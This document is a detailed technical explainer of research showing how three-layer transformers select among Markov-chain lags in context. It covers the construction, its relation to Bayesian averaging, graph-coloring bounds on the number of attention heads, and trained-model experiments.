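$$s_{ij} = \ln P(x_j \to x_i) + \begin{cases} +\lambda & \text{if } i-j \in \mathcal{K}\\ -\lambda & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$ is large, so positions at other lags get practically no attention. Softmax turns the logarithm back into a probability, so the attention on lag $k$ is

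$$\tilde p_{i,k} = \frac{P(x_{i-k} \to x_i)}{\sum_{r \in \mathcal{K}} P(x_{i-r} \to x_i)}.$$

Position 5 in the example holds an A. The tokens at lags 1, 2 and 3 are A, B and A, and the probabilities that they would lead to an A are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Dividing each probability by their sum, 1.9, gives attention weights of 0.47, 0.05 and 0.47. Each weight is also the probability that its lag produced this token, if we judge by this token alone and treat the lags as equally likely beforehand.

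This head differs from the usual fixed-lag head because, although position determines which lags it can read, the tokens determine how it splits its attention among them. It also relies on having the transition matrix in its weights, so it wouldn't work if the matrix changed with every sequence.

Because the head averages what it reads, the weight on each lag can't be recovered from the token part of its output alone. At position 5 that part is 95% A and 5% B, but the A came from both lag 1 and lag 3, in unknown proportions. The model is a disentangled transformer, however, and each position also has a code with a single 1 in its own slot. Averaging these codes puts 0.47 in slots 2 and 4 and 0.05 in slot 3. The model can read the weight for lag $k$ at position $i$ from slot $i-k$.

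The table shows what the first layer stores at each informative position.

| Position | Token | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 5 | A | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 6 | B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 7 | A | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 8 | B | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 9 | B | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 10 | A | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| **Total** | | **1.33** | **2.05** | **3.62** |

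No single position is enough to identify the lag, and position 8 indicates the wrong one. The column totals clearly indicate lag 3, so the remaining layers have to add up the columns and use the totals.

### Layer 2: collecting the evidence without mixing it

Here, a head that added up the evidence by attending equally to all earlier positions would mix the lags together. Position 9 stores its lag-1 weight in slot 8, since 9 − 1 = 8, and position 10 stores its lag-2 weight in the same slot. A head that reads both positions adds the two weights, and later layers can't separate them.

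Positions three apart don't have this problem. Position 10 uses slots 7 to 9, position 7 uses slots 4 to 6 and position 4 uses slots 1 to 3. One head can therefore average these three positions without any overlap. It leaves out four of the seven informative positions, so the construction adds two more heads with the same spacing, each shifted by one place. At position 10, the three heads hold evidence for the following lags in each slot:

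| Head | Reads positions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 7, 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6, 9 | – | – | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 5, 8 | – | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | – |

All three heads attend by position alone and skip the first three positions, which contain no evidence about the lag. In general, this layer needs $K$ heads for $K$ contiguous lags. Sets of lags with gaps sometimes need more heads than lags. A version of the layer with one head works for any two lags.

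The construction still works if the second layer has only the first head, but D'Angelo and colleagues calculate that a single head uses only about one in $K$ of the available positions. In the example, those are positions 4, 7 and 10, which also happen to favor lag 3. In a sequence of 128 tokens, one head would use 42 of the 125 informative positions.

### Layer 3: the selective induction head

The last layer's single head must choose which position to copy from. The model is at position 10 and predicts token 11, so the candidates are position 10 for lag 1, position 9 for lag 2 and position 8 for lag 3. A large position term restricts attention to these three, as in the first layer but shifted by one place.

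Each candidate's logit should then reflect the evidence for its own lag. For position 8, the head has to add up the lag-3 entries, which are in slots 1, 4 and 7 of the first head's output, slots 3 and 6 of the second's and slots 2 and 5 of the third's. It finds them as follows:

1. The second-layer heads average position codes as well as evidence, so every position also stores a record of where these heads read from. At position 8, the first of them read from positions 5 and 8.
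2. A fixed matrix with a pattern that repeats every three places turns this record into a filter that lets through slots 1, 4, 7 and 10. (Slot 10 is empty.)
3. The filter is part of the key at position 8, and the collected evidence is part of the query at position 10. Their dot product is the sum of the lag-3 entries from the first head.
4. The same matrix does this for the other two heads, and the three results add up.

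The filters at positions 9 and 10 select the lag-2 and lag-1 entries in the same way. D'Angelo and colleagues also describe a variant that builds the filter directly from each candidate's position code.

The resulting attention weight for lag $k$ is

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{\exp\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{T-\hat k}\sum_{i=\hat k+1}^{T}\tilde p_{i,k}\Big)}{\sum_{m\in\mathcal{K}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{T-\hat k}\sum_{i=\hat k+1}^{T}\tilde p_{i,m}\Big)},$$

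where $\beta$ sets how strongly the head favors the lag with the most evidence. In the example, the averages inside the exponentials are 0.19 for lag 1, 0.29 for lag 2 and 0.52 for lag 3. With a large $\beta$, nearly all the attention goes to position 8. The head copies the B there, and the output matrix, which contains the transition probabilities, turns it into a prediction of 90% B and 10% A.

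The formula is exact only when the second-layer heads all read the same number of positions. At length 10, the first head averages three positions and the others average two, so each position the first head reads counts for less. The averages are 0.21, 0.28 and 0.51 instead. The difference disappears as the sequence gets longer.

D'Angelo and colleagues call this circuit a selective induction head. It reads from a distance that depends on the evidence computed for each lag in earlier layers, whereas an ordinary induction head searches for a matching context. It can only select among the lags built into its weights during training.

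### How close is this to Bayesian averaging?

Both methods give each lag a score, exponentiate the scores and divide by the total. For the Bayesian average the score is a sum of log probabilities:

$$\sum_{i=\hat k+1}^{T} \ln P(x_{i-k}\to x_i).$$

The transformer uses $\beta$ times an average of the shares $\tilde p_{i,k}$. This changes two things.

First, a share always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a log probability can be arbitrarily negative. If a lag would require a transition that the matrix makes impossible, the Bayesian average rules out that lag after one token. The transformer only records a share of zero for that token, so it can still select the lag if the lag explains the other tokens well. The transformer and maximum likelihood can therefore select different lags in a short sequence.

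Second, an average doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. Bayesian weights get more extreme as evidence accumulates, but the transformer's confidence has to come from $\beta$. For the ten-token example, its formula gives these weights:

| $\beta$ | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 32% | 40% |
| 10 | 3% | 9% | 87% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 100 | about 0 | about 0 | about 100% |

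A $\beta$ between 25 and 30 comes close to the Bayesian weights here, but no single $\beta$ is right for every sequence length. In a very long lag-3 sequence from the same chain, the average shares settle at about 0.49 for lag 3 and 0.26 for each other lag. With $\beta=10$, the attention on lag 3 therefore levels off at 83%, while its Bayesian weight approaches 100%.

A large $\beta$ avoids this but makes the model overconfident early on. D'Angelo and colleagues compared values from 1 to 100 for lags {1,2,3} and found that the formula matches maximum likelihood when $\beta$ is large. They set $\beta$ to 100 in their constructed transformers, so the model effectively picks one lag, which is closer to maximum likelihood than to the Bayesian average.

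### Does the right lag always win?

In a long sequence, the average share of each lag approaches its expected value. With a large $\beta$, the transformer therefore chooses correctly as long as the true lag $k$ has the highest expected share. D'Angelo and colleagues state this as a claim: for every other lag $r$ in the set,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde p_{i,r}] \le \mathbb{E}[\tilde p_{i,k}].$$

They prove it in some cases and leave the general proof to future work.

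One proven case is a set of two lags. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of each possible next token $x$ given the token at the true lag, and $q(x)$ its probability given the token at the other lag. The actual next token follows $p$, so the expected lead of the true lag is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{p(x)-q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)} = \frac12\sum_x \frac{(p(x)-q(x))^2}{p(x)+q(x)} \ge 0.$$

The two sums are equal because $\sum_x (p^2-q^2)/(p+q) = \sum_x (p-q) = 0$. The lead is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are identical, in which case both lags give the same prediction, so the choice between them doesn't matter.

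The second proven case covers larger sets of candidate lags, where the tokens at those lags are independent of each other. The tokens at lags $k$ and $r$ are then interchangeable, so the proof pairs each context with the one in which they swap places. Each pair contributes a squared difference, which can't be negative.

For the lag set {1,2,3}, this condition holds only when the true lag is 3, because the three candidates then belong to three different interleaved chains. When the true lag is 2, the tokens at lags 1 and 3 belong to the same chain, and when it is 1, all three do. The proof therefore covers only one of the three kinds of sequence in the main example. D'Angelo and colleagues say that similar techniques work for symmetric transition matrices, like the one in the A and B example. They also prove the inequality for raw transition probabilities instead of shares, but softmax always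 produces shares.

With only two possible tokens, the claim holds for any lag set and any matrix. Suppose the token at the true lag gives A a probability of $a$, the token at another lag gives it $b$, and the average over all $K$ lags is $m$. For that context, the true lag's expected lead works out to

$$\frac{(a-b)(a-m)}{K\,m(1-m)}.$$

If the two tokens are the same, $a=b$ and the lead is zero. If they differ, every lag predicts A with probability $a$ or $b$, so $m$ lies between $a$ and $b$. Both factors in the numerator then have the same sign, so the lead is positive.

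This argument fails for three or more tokens, because a third lag can move the average past $a$. Suppose the next-token probabilities are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) given the token at the true lag, (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) given the token at a second lag, and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) given the token at a third. In this context, the true lag's expected share is 0.02 lower than the second lag's. A general proof would have to show that other contexts always offset cases like this.

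The numerical evidence is encouraging. D'Angelo and colleagues drew 12 lags between 1 and 30, and 1,000 random transition matrices for ten tokens. For each combination of lag and matrix, they generated 1,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens and compared the true lag's average share with the highest average share among the other lags. The true lag's share was always larger, by roughly 0.02 to 0.035, which is substantial given that an equal split among 12 lags would give each a share of 0.083. In the individual sequences they plotted, the true lag also had the largest share from early on. But matrices drawn at random tend to resemble one another, so the test provides little evidence about unusual ones, where a counterexample would probably be found.

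### When the lag changes from token to token

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* uses the same first layer for a harder task. The lag is no longer the same throughout a sequence. For each new token, the process draws a lag from 1 to $m$ at random, with probabilities $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_m$ that are specific to the sequence:

$$P(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1}) = \sum_{g=1}^{m} \lambda_g\, P(x_{t-g} \to x_t).$$

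With five tokens and four lags, this model has 23 free parameters, compared with 2,500 for a general order-4 chain. The transition matrix is again known, but the transformer now has to estimate how much each lag contributes instead of picking one.

The best prediction uses the average of $\lambda$ over everything consistent with the sequence, and this average has no simple formula. Mirror descent offers an approximation. It is a version of gradient descent for probabilities, which multiplies each weight by a factor and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. At equal weights, the gradient of the log likelihood for lag $g$ is $m$ times the total of the first-layer shares. One step with step size $\eta$ therefore gives

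$$\hat\lambda_g = \frac{\exp\big(\eta\, m \sum_i \tilde p_{i,g}\big)}{\sum_{h}\exp\big(\eta\, m \sum_i \tilde p_{i,h}\big)}.$$

This is the selective induction head's formula with $\beta = \eta\,m\,(T-m)$. The formula was a rough substitute for the Bayesian weights when each sequence had one lag, but here D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that with $\eta = 1/(m+1)$ it agrees with the Bayesian average to first order when the evidence is weak, as it is in short sequences. For the totals in the A and B example, this step size gives weights of 12%, 21% and 67%. These weights should be much less extreme than 99.8% for lag 3, because a lag may now have produced only some of the tokens, so a few mismatches are weaker evidence against it.

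The approximation gets worse in long sequences. The step size has to shrink in proportion to $1/T$ to keep the update stable, and averaging the shares does this. But the shares are still calculated as if all lags were equally likely, even when there is evidence in the sequence that they aren't. A second step would recalculate each share using the new weights, and a few such steps bring the estimate much closer to the Bayesian average. Continuing until the weights stop changing gives the maximum likelihood estimate, which predicts less well.

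This version needs only one head per layer because, when its first-layer head reads from lag $g$, it adds a vector that marks the lag rather than the position it read from. Position 5 in the example would store 0.47, 0.05 and 0.47 in slots for lags 1, 2 and 3, and every other position would use the same three slots. The second-layer head can then average all the informative positions without mixing lags, and the result is exactly 0.19, 0.29 and 0.52 even at length 10.

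The vectors also stay small. With five tokens, three lags and sequences of 128 tokens, the final vector has 58 numbers, compared with 2,128 in the construction with absolute positions. The three second-layer heads in that construction therefore result from labeling evidence by position, and the task doesn't require them.

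## How many heads do lags with gaps between them need?

The second layer of the lag-choosing construction needs three heads for the lags {1,2,3} but four for {1,3,4}, although both sets contain three lags. D'Angelo and colleagues worked out a few such cases by hand. Finding the number of heads for any set of lags is a coloring problem that mathematicians have studied since the 1980s. This problem arises only when the model stores its evidence by position rather than by lag.

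### When two positions collide

Position $i$ keeps its share for lag $k$ in slot $i-k$, so a second-layer head mixes lags if it reads two positions that use the same slot for different lags. This happens to positions $i$ and $j$ when $i-k=j-r$ for two different lags $k$ and $r$, or in other words when

$$i-j = k-r.$$

A head therefore keeps its evidence unmixed only if it never reads two positions whose distance equals the difference between two lags. The layer also needs enough heads to read every informative position without losing information.

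For {1,3}, the only difference is 2. Neighboring positions can share a head, but positions two apart can't. Two heads are enough if each one reads two positions, skips two, reads two and so on. At position 10, their slots hold evidence for the following lags:

| Head | Reads positions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 9, 10 | – | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
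| 2 | 4, 7, 8 | 3 | – | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | – | – |

The differences between the lags in {1,3,4} are 1, 2 and 3. Positions 11 and 12 now collide, because position 11 stores its lag-3 share in slot 8 and position 12 stores its lag-4 share there. Any four positions in a row collide with one another, so they need four different heads. Each head reads every fourth position, as it would for {1,2,3,4}, but the slots that lag 2 would have filled stay empty.

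According to D'Angelo and colleagues, the number of heads needed for a set with gaps lies between the number of lags and the largest lag minus the smallest, plus one. The upper limit comes from treating the set as if it had no gaps. The lower limit holds because slot $s$ can receive a share from position $s+k$ for every lag $k$, and all these positions collide. The best number of heads depends on the reading patterns, and they considered a general formula for these patterns beyond the scope of their work.

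### Coloring the positions

The no-overlap condition determines the minimum number of heads, although D'Angelo and colleagues don't say so. Suppose each head has its own color, and each position takes the color of the head that reads it. Two positions must then have different colors whenever the distance between them equals the difference between two lags. For long sequences, the minimum number of heads is the smallest number of colors that satisfies this rule.

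Any such coloring also works with the third layer if the heads count positions back from the current one. To score the candidate at position $j$, the third layer passes slot $s$ of a head's output if that head reads the position $j-1-s$ places back. In the {1,3} example, head 1 reads the positions 0, 1, 4 and 5 places back. For the candidate at position 8, the third layer therefore passes slots 7, 6, 3 and 2, which contain exactly this head's evidence for lag 3.

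The simplest colorings use remainders. *2-Distance Colorings of Integer Distance Graphs* (2016) states that $p$ colors are enough if none of the forbidden distances is a multiple of $p$, because each number can take its remainder on division by $p$ as its color. The lags {1,2,6} have differences 1, 4 and 5, none of which is a multiple of 3, so three heads that each read every third position are enough. Treating the set as contiguous takes six. The lags {3,5,7} have differences 2 and 4, so they also need three heads rather than five.

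An integer distance graph links every pair of integers separated by one of a chosen set of distances. Oravcová and Soták (2024), in *On a problem concerning integer distance graphs*, cite a proof that such a graph needs at most one more color than the number of distances. If we color the integers from left to right, each has at most one earlier neighbor per distance, so with one extra color, at least one is always available.

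Since $K$ lags have at most $K(K-1)/2$ different differences, they never need more than

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}+1$$

heads, however far apart they are. That is four heads for three lags and seven for four lags.

The lags {1,2,101} show how many heads this can save. Treating them as contiguous takes 101 heads, but four are enough. The heads take turns in the order 1, 2, 3 for 31 rounds and then in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 for two rounds, so the pattern repeats every 101 positions. The differences between the lags are 1, 99 and 100. Because 99 and 100 are two and one short of a full repeat, the pattern only has to assign different heads to positions that are one or two places apart, which it does.

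### Three lags need three heads or four

Cervantes and Krebs (2023), in *A generalization of Zhu's theorem on six-valent integer distance graphs*, give a new proof of a theorem from 2002 in which Zhu settled every set of three distances. Applied to the differences between three lags, it gives a simple test:

1. Take the two gaps between neighboring lags, and divide both by their greatest common divisor.
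2. If the results leave the same remainder on division by 3, three heads are enough. Otherwise, the lags need four.

The gaps in {1,2,6} are 1 and 4, which both leave remainder 1, so three heads are enough. The gaps in {1,3,4} are 2 and 1, which leave different remainders, so this set needs four. The division in step 1 matters for a set such as {1,4,10}, whose gaps of 3 and 6 both leave remainder 0. Dividing them by their common divisor, 3, gives 1 and 2, so the set needs four heads. The division is valid because a common divisor splits the graph into separate identical copies, as Oravcová and Soták explain.

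For lag sets, a short argument shows why the remainders matter. Call the reduced gaps $x$ and $y$, and suppose that three heads are enough:

1. Positions $n$, $n+x$ and $n+x+y$ all collide, so they use all three heads. The same is true of $n+x$, $n+x+y$ and $n+2x+y$. Since these two groups have two positions in common, the remaining ones, $n$ and $n+2x+y$, must use the same head.
2. Positions $n$, $n+y$ and $n+x+y$ also use all three heads. Comparing them with the first group in step 1 shows that $n+x$ and $n+y$ use the same head.
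3. The pattern of heads therefore repeats after $2x+y$ places and also after $y-x$ places, so it repeats after the difference between these, $3x$.
4. Since $x$ and $y$ have no common divisor, $y-x$ and $3x$ can have no common divisor except 3. If $y-x$ isn't a multiple of 3, the pattern repeats after a single place. Every position then uses the same head, which is impossible.

If $y-x$ is a multiple of 3, then none of $x$, $y$ and $x+y$ is divisible by 3, so coloring by remainder mod 3 works. Otherwise, four heads are enough by the general bound. Cervantes and Krebs also show that, after the same division, an optimal pattern never has to be longer than the sum of the two largest differences.

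### When the number of heads equals the number of lags

Oravcová and Soták report that no complete answer is known for four or more distances, and four lags usually have at least four distinct differences between them. But it is known that a lag set can reach the lower limit of one head per lag if and only if it tiles the integers, which means that shifted copies of it can cover every integer exactly once.

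When there are as many heads as lags, the positions that could fill a given slot must all use different heads, so each head fills every slot exactly once, except at the ends of the sequence. In the {1,3} example, each position that head 1 reads fills a mirror image of the lag set, and these copies fit together to fill slots 2 to 9 without gaps or overlaps. For {1,3,4}, the copies don't fit together this way, so some slots stay empty.

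*Polychromatic Colorings on the Integers* (Axenovich, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2017) proves in general that a set of $n$ integers tiles exactly when the integers can be colored with $n$ colors so that every shifted copy of the set contains all $n$ colors. Its examples include {0,1,5}, which tiles and is {1,2,6} shifted down by one, and {0,1,3}, which doesn't tile and is a shifted mirror image of {1,3,4}.

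If the number of lags is a power of a prime, $p^\alpha$, a test by Newman determines whether the set tiles. The test uses the highest power of $p$ that divides the difference between each pair of lags. The set tiles if and only if at most $\alpha$ different powers appear. For four lags, $p$ and $\alpha$ are both 2. The differences in {1,2,5,6} give only the powers 1 and 4, so four heads are enough. The differences in {1,2,6,7} give 1, 2 and 4, so this set needs more than four heads. Five are enough by the general bound, because the set has only four distinct differences.

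The table compares the range that D'Angelo and colleagues give with the minimum that follows from the coloring argument.

| Lags | Differences | Range | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,3} | 2 | 2 to 3 | 2 |
| {1,2,6} | 1, 4, 5 | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| {3,5,7} | 2, 4 | 3 to 5 | 3 |
| {1,3,4} | 1, 2, 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 |
| {1,2,101} | 1, 99, 100 | 3 to 101 | 4 |
| {1,2,5,6} | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 4 to 6 | 4 |
| {1,2,6,7} | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 4 to 7 | 5 |

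For other numbers of lags, the test uses a polynomial with one power of $X$ for each lag. In *Tiling the integers with translates of one finite set*, Coven and Meyerowitz found two conditions on the polynomial's factors that guarantee a tiling. They also proved that every tiling set meets both conditions if its size has at most two different prime factors. In *Coven–Meyerowitz T2 necessity through coprime stripe collapse*, Prajapati (2026) proved the same result for every size, with a computer-checked proof of the missing step.

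For {1,2,6}, moved down by one, the polynomial is

$$1+X+X^5=(1+X+X^2)(1-X^2+X^3).$$

The factor $1+X+X^2$ equals 3 at $X=1$, which matches the number of lags, as the first condition requires. The polynomial for {1,3,4} has no such factor. The second condition matters only when the number of lags has at least two different prime factors.

A computer can check both conditions in time that grows polynomially with the distance between the smallest and largest lags. The new proof changes little for lag sets of realistic size, because it matters only when the number of lags has at least three different prime factors, and the smallest such number is 30.

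### One head for any two lags

By the coloring argument, any two lags need two heads, but D'Angelo and colleagues found a way to use only one by changing the third layer. If the lags are $d$ apart, the head reads $d$ positions, skips the next $d$, and repeats this pattern. For {1,3}, this is head 1 from the example above.

At position 10, this head reads positions 5, 6, 9 and 10. At position 8, it reads positions 4, 7 and 8, which are the informative positions it misses at position 10. Positions 10 and 8 therefore hold all the evidence between them, and they are also the two candidates for the next prediction, position 10 for lag 1 and position 8 for lag 3. The third layer therefore takes the evidence from the keys of both candidates, whereas the original construction takes it all from the query at position 10.

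The logit for each candidate is the evidence for its own lag minus the evidence for the other lag:

$$z_{10}=\frac{\beta}{4}\sum_{i\in\{5,6,9,10\}}(\tilde p_{i,1}-\tilde p_{i,3}), \qquad z_8=\frac{\beta}{3}\sum_{i\in\{4,7,8\}}(\tilde p_{i,3}-\tilde p_{i,1}).$$

With two candidates, the attention weights depend only on the difference $z_{10}-z_8$, and that difference includes every informative position. In the earlier sequence A A B A A B A B B A, each token repeats the one it depends on with probability 0.9. If the possible lags are 1 and 3, the logits are $-0.40\beta$ for position 10 and $0.53\beta$ for position 8. A large $\beta$ therefore puts nearly all the attention on position 8, which is correct because the true lag is 3.

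The subtraction is unnecessary because the two shares at each position always add up to one, though it would let this construction work even if they didn't. If each key counted only the evidence for its own lag, the logits would be $0.30\beta$ and $0.77\beta$. Their difference would be half as large, and doubling $\beta$ would restore the same attention weights.

This method doesn't extend directly to three lags. For {1,2,3}, a single head that reads every third position leaves the evidence from positions 4, 7 and 10 at the lag-1 candidate, from positions 6 and 9 at the lag-2 candidate, and from positions 5 and 8 at the lag-3 candidate. The comparison between lags 1 and 2 then doesn't use the evidence from positions 5 and 8.

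Subtraction can't fix this, because the evidence at the lag-1 candidate has to support one comparison with lag 2 and another with lag 3, but the candidate has only one logit. A single number is enough for two lags, since one share determines the other, but with three lags, a share of 0.4 for lag 1 doesn't determine how the remaining 0.6 divides between lags 2 and 3. This rules out only this way of dividing the evidence between the keys, not every single-head solution.

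### What is lost with too few heads

With too few heads, the model has less evidence for choosing a lag. For $K$ contiguous lags with largest lag $\hat k$, D'Angelo and colleagues calculate that one head uses

$$\frac{T-\hat k-1}{K}+1$$

positions of a sequence of length $T$, rounded down to a whole number. With lags 1 to 5 and 128 tokens, that is 25 of the 123 informative positions.

For the lags {1,3,4}, one head reads 31 of 124 positions and three heads read 93. No other reading pattern can do better, because a head can read at most one of any four consecutive positions. A model with one head per lag therefore misses a quarter of the evidence. A model with only one head needs a sequence about four times as long to collect as many observations as a model that reads every position.

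The amount of evidence lost also depends on which positions the heads read. For {1,2,6}, three heads cover only half of the positions if they follow the pattern for six contiguous lags, but they cover all of them if each reads every third position. For {1,2,101}, the fourth head reads only two of every 101 positions, so leaving it out loses about 2% of the evidence.

Unnecessary heads make the vectors longer. With five possible tokens and sequences of 128 tokens, using six heads instead of three for the lags {1,2,6} makes the final vector 75% longer.

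D'Angelo and colleagues also varied the number of second-layer heads in standard transformers trained on lags 1 to 5. Predictions came closer to maximum likelihood with each added head up to five, and further heads didn't help. This agrees with the construction but doesn't test the coloring argument, because the minimum number of heads for contiguous lags equals their range. The lags {1,2,6} would test it better, since improvement should stop at three heads if the model learns the best pattern and at six if it treats the set as contiguous.

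## Do trained models choose among lags as the construction does?

Trained transformers with enough second-layer heads choose among lags about as accurately as the construction, and their first and third layers attend in nearly the same way as the construction's. With fewer heads, they outperform the construction, and D'Angelo and colleagues could not work out how.

### The experiments

The trained models, both disentangled and standard, had three layers. Each training step used 256 new sequences of 128 tokens, with each token drawn from five possible symbols. The standard models used learned token and position vectors of length 64 or 128, and queries and keys of length 32.

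The error measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-token probabilities $p$ and the model's prediction $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The error is zero for a perfect prediction. In the earlier chain of As and Bs, where each token repeats the one it depends on with probability 0.9, a model that copies an A instead of a B has an error of 1.76. An average error of 0.01 would mean the model copies the wrong token about once in 176 predictions.

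For each lag set, the construction matched maximum likelihood when it used the number of second-layer heads listed in the table. This comparison is by eye, because the researchers plotted the errors as curves against position in the sequence.

| Lags | Heads in the construction | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | 3 | Match the construction |
| {1,3,4} | 4 | Match the construction |
| {1,2,3,4,5} | 5 | Match the construction |
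| {1,3} | 1 | Match it, and seem to do slightly better on short sequences |

For {1,3}, the trained models were closer to the Bayesian average than to maximum likelihood early in the sequence. This may be because the models can be less confident when there is little evidence, whereas the construction uses the same multiplier, $\beta = 100$, at every position. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* points out that absolute position vectors could in principle let this multiplier vary with position, and the standard models had such vectors.

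Two-layer models failed on the lag set {1,2,3} with all four combinations of one or three heads per layer. A likely reason is that each of the construction's three steps needs the result of the one before. Training didn't find a two-layer solution, but one could still exist.

Models with four and five layers did no better than those with three, although they had some room to improve, since the Bayesian average beats maximum likelihood on short sequences. Depth did help in the mixture task, where the lag changes from token to token. The three-layer models matched one step of mirror descent, and a five-layer model performed about as well as two steps.

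### Comparing the attention maps

The most detailed comparison is between a trained standard model, a trained disentangled model and the construction. It uses the lags {3,5,7} and a test sequence whose true lag is 3.

- **Layer 1:** The maps are nearly identical. Each position attends to the tokens 3, 5 and 7 places back and divides its attention according to the transition probabilities, which the trained models had to learn.
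- **Layer 2:** All three maps have diagonal stripes, but the trained models' stripes are arranged somewhat differently.
- **Layer 3:** The maps are nearly identical again. Attention falls on the token that lag 3 selects for the next prediction, which is two places back from the current position.

(The caption in the published version lists the first and second layers as the similar ones, which appears to be a mistake.) In further maps for {1,2,3} and {1,3,4}, the third layer's attention shifts when the true lag of the test sequence changes.

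D'Angelo and colleagues suggest that the second layers differ because there are several valid ways to combine the evidence. The coloring argument supports this for {3,5,7}. Positions two or four apart need different heads, so the even positions must cycle through three heads in some order, and so must the odd positions. The two orders don't have to agree, which gives six patterns, not counting those that differ only in how the heads are named. For example, each head can read every third position, or read two neighboring positions and skip the next four.

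For {1,2,3}, only one pattern uses three heads and loses no evidence. So if the second layer of a trained three-head model differed from the construction on that set, the existence of several valid patterns couldn't explain the difference.

### Better results with fewer heads

With a single second-layer head, the construction skips most positions to avoid mixing evidence for different lags. Trained models with one such head had lower errors than the construction. On the lag set {1,2,3,4,5}, trained models with fewer than five heads still fell short of maximum likelihood, so they hadn't avoided the problem completely.

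The attention maps don't explain the advantage. D'Angelo and colleagues plotted them for models with one, two and three second-layer heads on the five-lag task, and each layer still seemed to do the same job as in the construction. They concluded that the second layer seemed to superpose information efficiently, by a mechanism they could not interpret.

There are at least three possible explanations, and nobody has tested them on these models.

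**The mixed evidence may still be useful.** Suppose one head reads every informative position equally. In the ten-token example A A B A A B A B B A, it reads positions 4 to 10, whose average is 7, and mixes their evidence for all three lags. Position $i$ stores its evidence for lag $k$ in slot $i-k$, so the average slot, weighted by the evidence, is 7 minus the average lag. Here the average slot is 4.67, so the average lag can be recovered as 7 − 4.67 = 2.33.

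This one number is enough for two possible lags but not for three, since an average of 2 could mean lag 2 or an even mixture of lags 1 and 3. Even so, in long sequences from the A and B chain, the average settles at 1.92 if the true lag is 1, at 2.00 if it is 2 and at 2.23 if it is 3. The third layer could tell them apart with logits of the form

$$z_k = t\,k\,\bar\ell - c_k,$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average lag, $t$ is a multiplier and the constants $c_k$ set the thresholds. The third layer can produce the first term by multiplying the average slot number by the position of each candidate, and its position weights can supply the rest.

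Overlap therefore doesn't have to destroy the evidence. Even so, a model using only the average lag might not beat the single-head construction, which reads fewer positions but keeps all three totals separate. A trained head could also use an intermediate strategy, such as reading some positions more strongly than others.

**The evidence may be spread over several positions.** The single-head construction for two lags already relies on evidence from more than one position. Its exact method doesn't extend to three lags, but a third layer that combined evidence from the current position and the candidates could still use more evidence than any single position holds.

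**A feed-forward layer may relabel the evidence.** Each position has its own position code as well as the slots it wrote to, so a nonlinear layer could compute which lag each slot represents. One second-layer head could then average everything without mixing lags. D'Angelo and colleagues include feed-forward layers in their general formula for standard transformers, but this explanation can't apply to all their trained standard models, because they describe at least some of them as attention-only.

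The closest follow-up, *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, avoids the problem by storing evidence by lag from the start. Its trained models have one head per layer and match its construction on sequences of 64 to 1,984 tokens. But they use relative positions, so their success doesn't explain how the earlier models worked with absolute positions.

### Fitting 128 positions into 64 numbers

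The standard models also matched the optimum with vectors of length 64, although the sequences had 128 positions. The construction gives every position its own slot, so its vectors must be much longer. D'Angelo and colleagues infer that the trained models store past transitions more efficiently.

This result is easier to explain than the one about heads, because the construction uses more space than it needs. For {1,2,3}, each second-layer head reads positions three apart, so all its evidence for one lag is in slots whose indices have the same remainder when divided by 3. The third layer needs only the total for each remainder, so three numbers per head are enough, or nine for three heads.

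The model also needs position codes, which can be approximate as long as they are precise enough to find the right lags. A vector of 64 numbers could plausibly hold all this without storing any evidence in overlapping form. Whether the trained models do it this way is unknown.

### Superposition in attention heads

In neural network research, superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), it arises because only a small fraction of possible features are active at any time, so they seldom interfere.

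The lag-choosing task is different because every position contributes evidence at once. Overlap could still work because the third layer needs only one total per lag, so interference at individual positions does little harm if it cancels out or affects all lags equally.

Whether whole heads can be in superposition was still a conjecture when *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) discussed it. The idea is that a model has more attention tasks than heads, so several heads share each task. An early toy example had turned out not to be quite what its discoverers thought. The evidence has since improved:

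- *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a feature that is active in questions starting with "Which". Three heads in the same layer each account for more than 10% of its variance.
- *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) split attention layers into simpler units and found that about a quarter of them were spread over several heads. It also cites an artificial example that fits five units into two heads.
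- *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes heads that look the same on average but attend differently on individual sequences. Their effects don't simply add up, which it treats as preliminary evidence of superposition.

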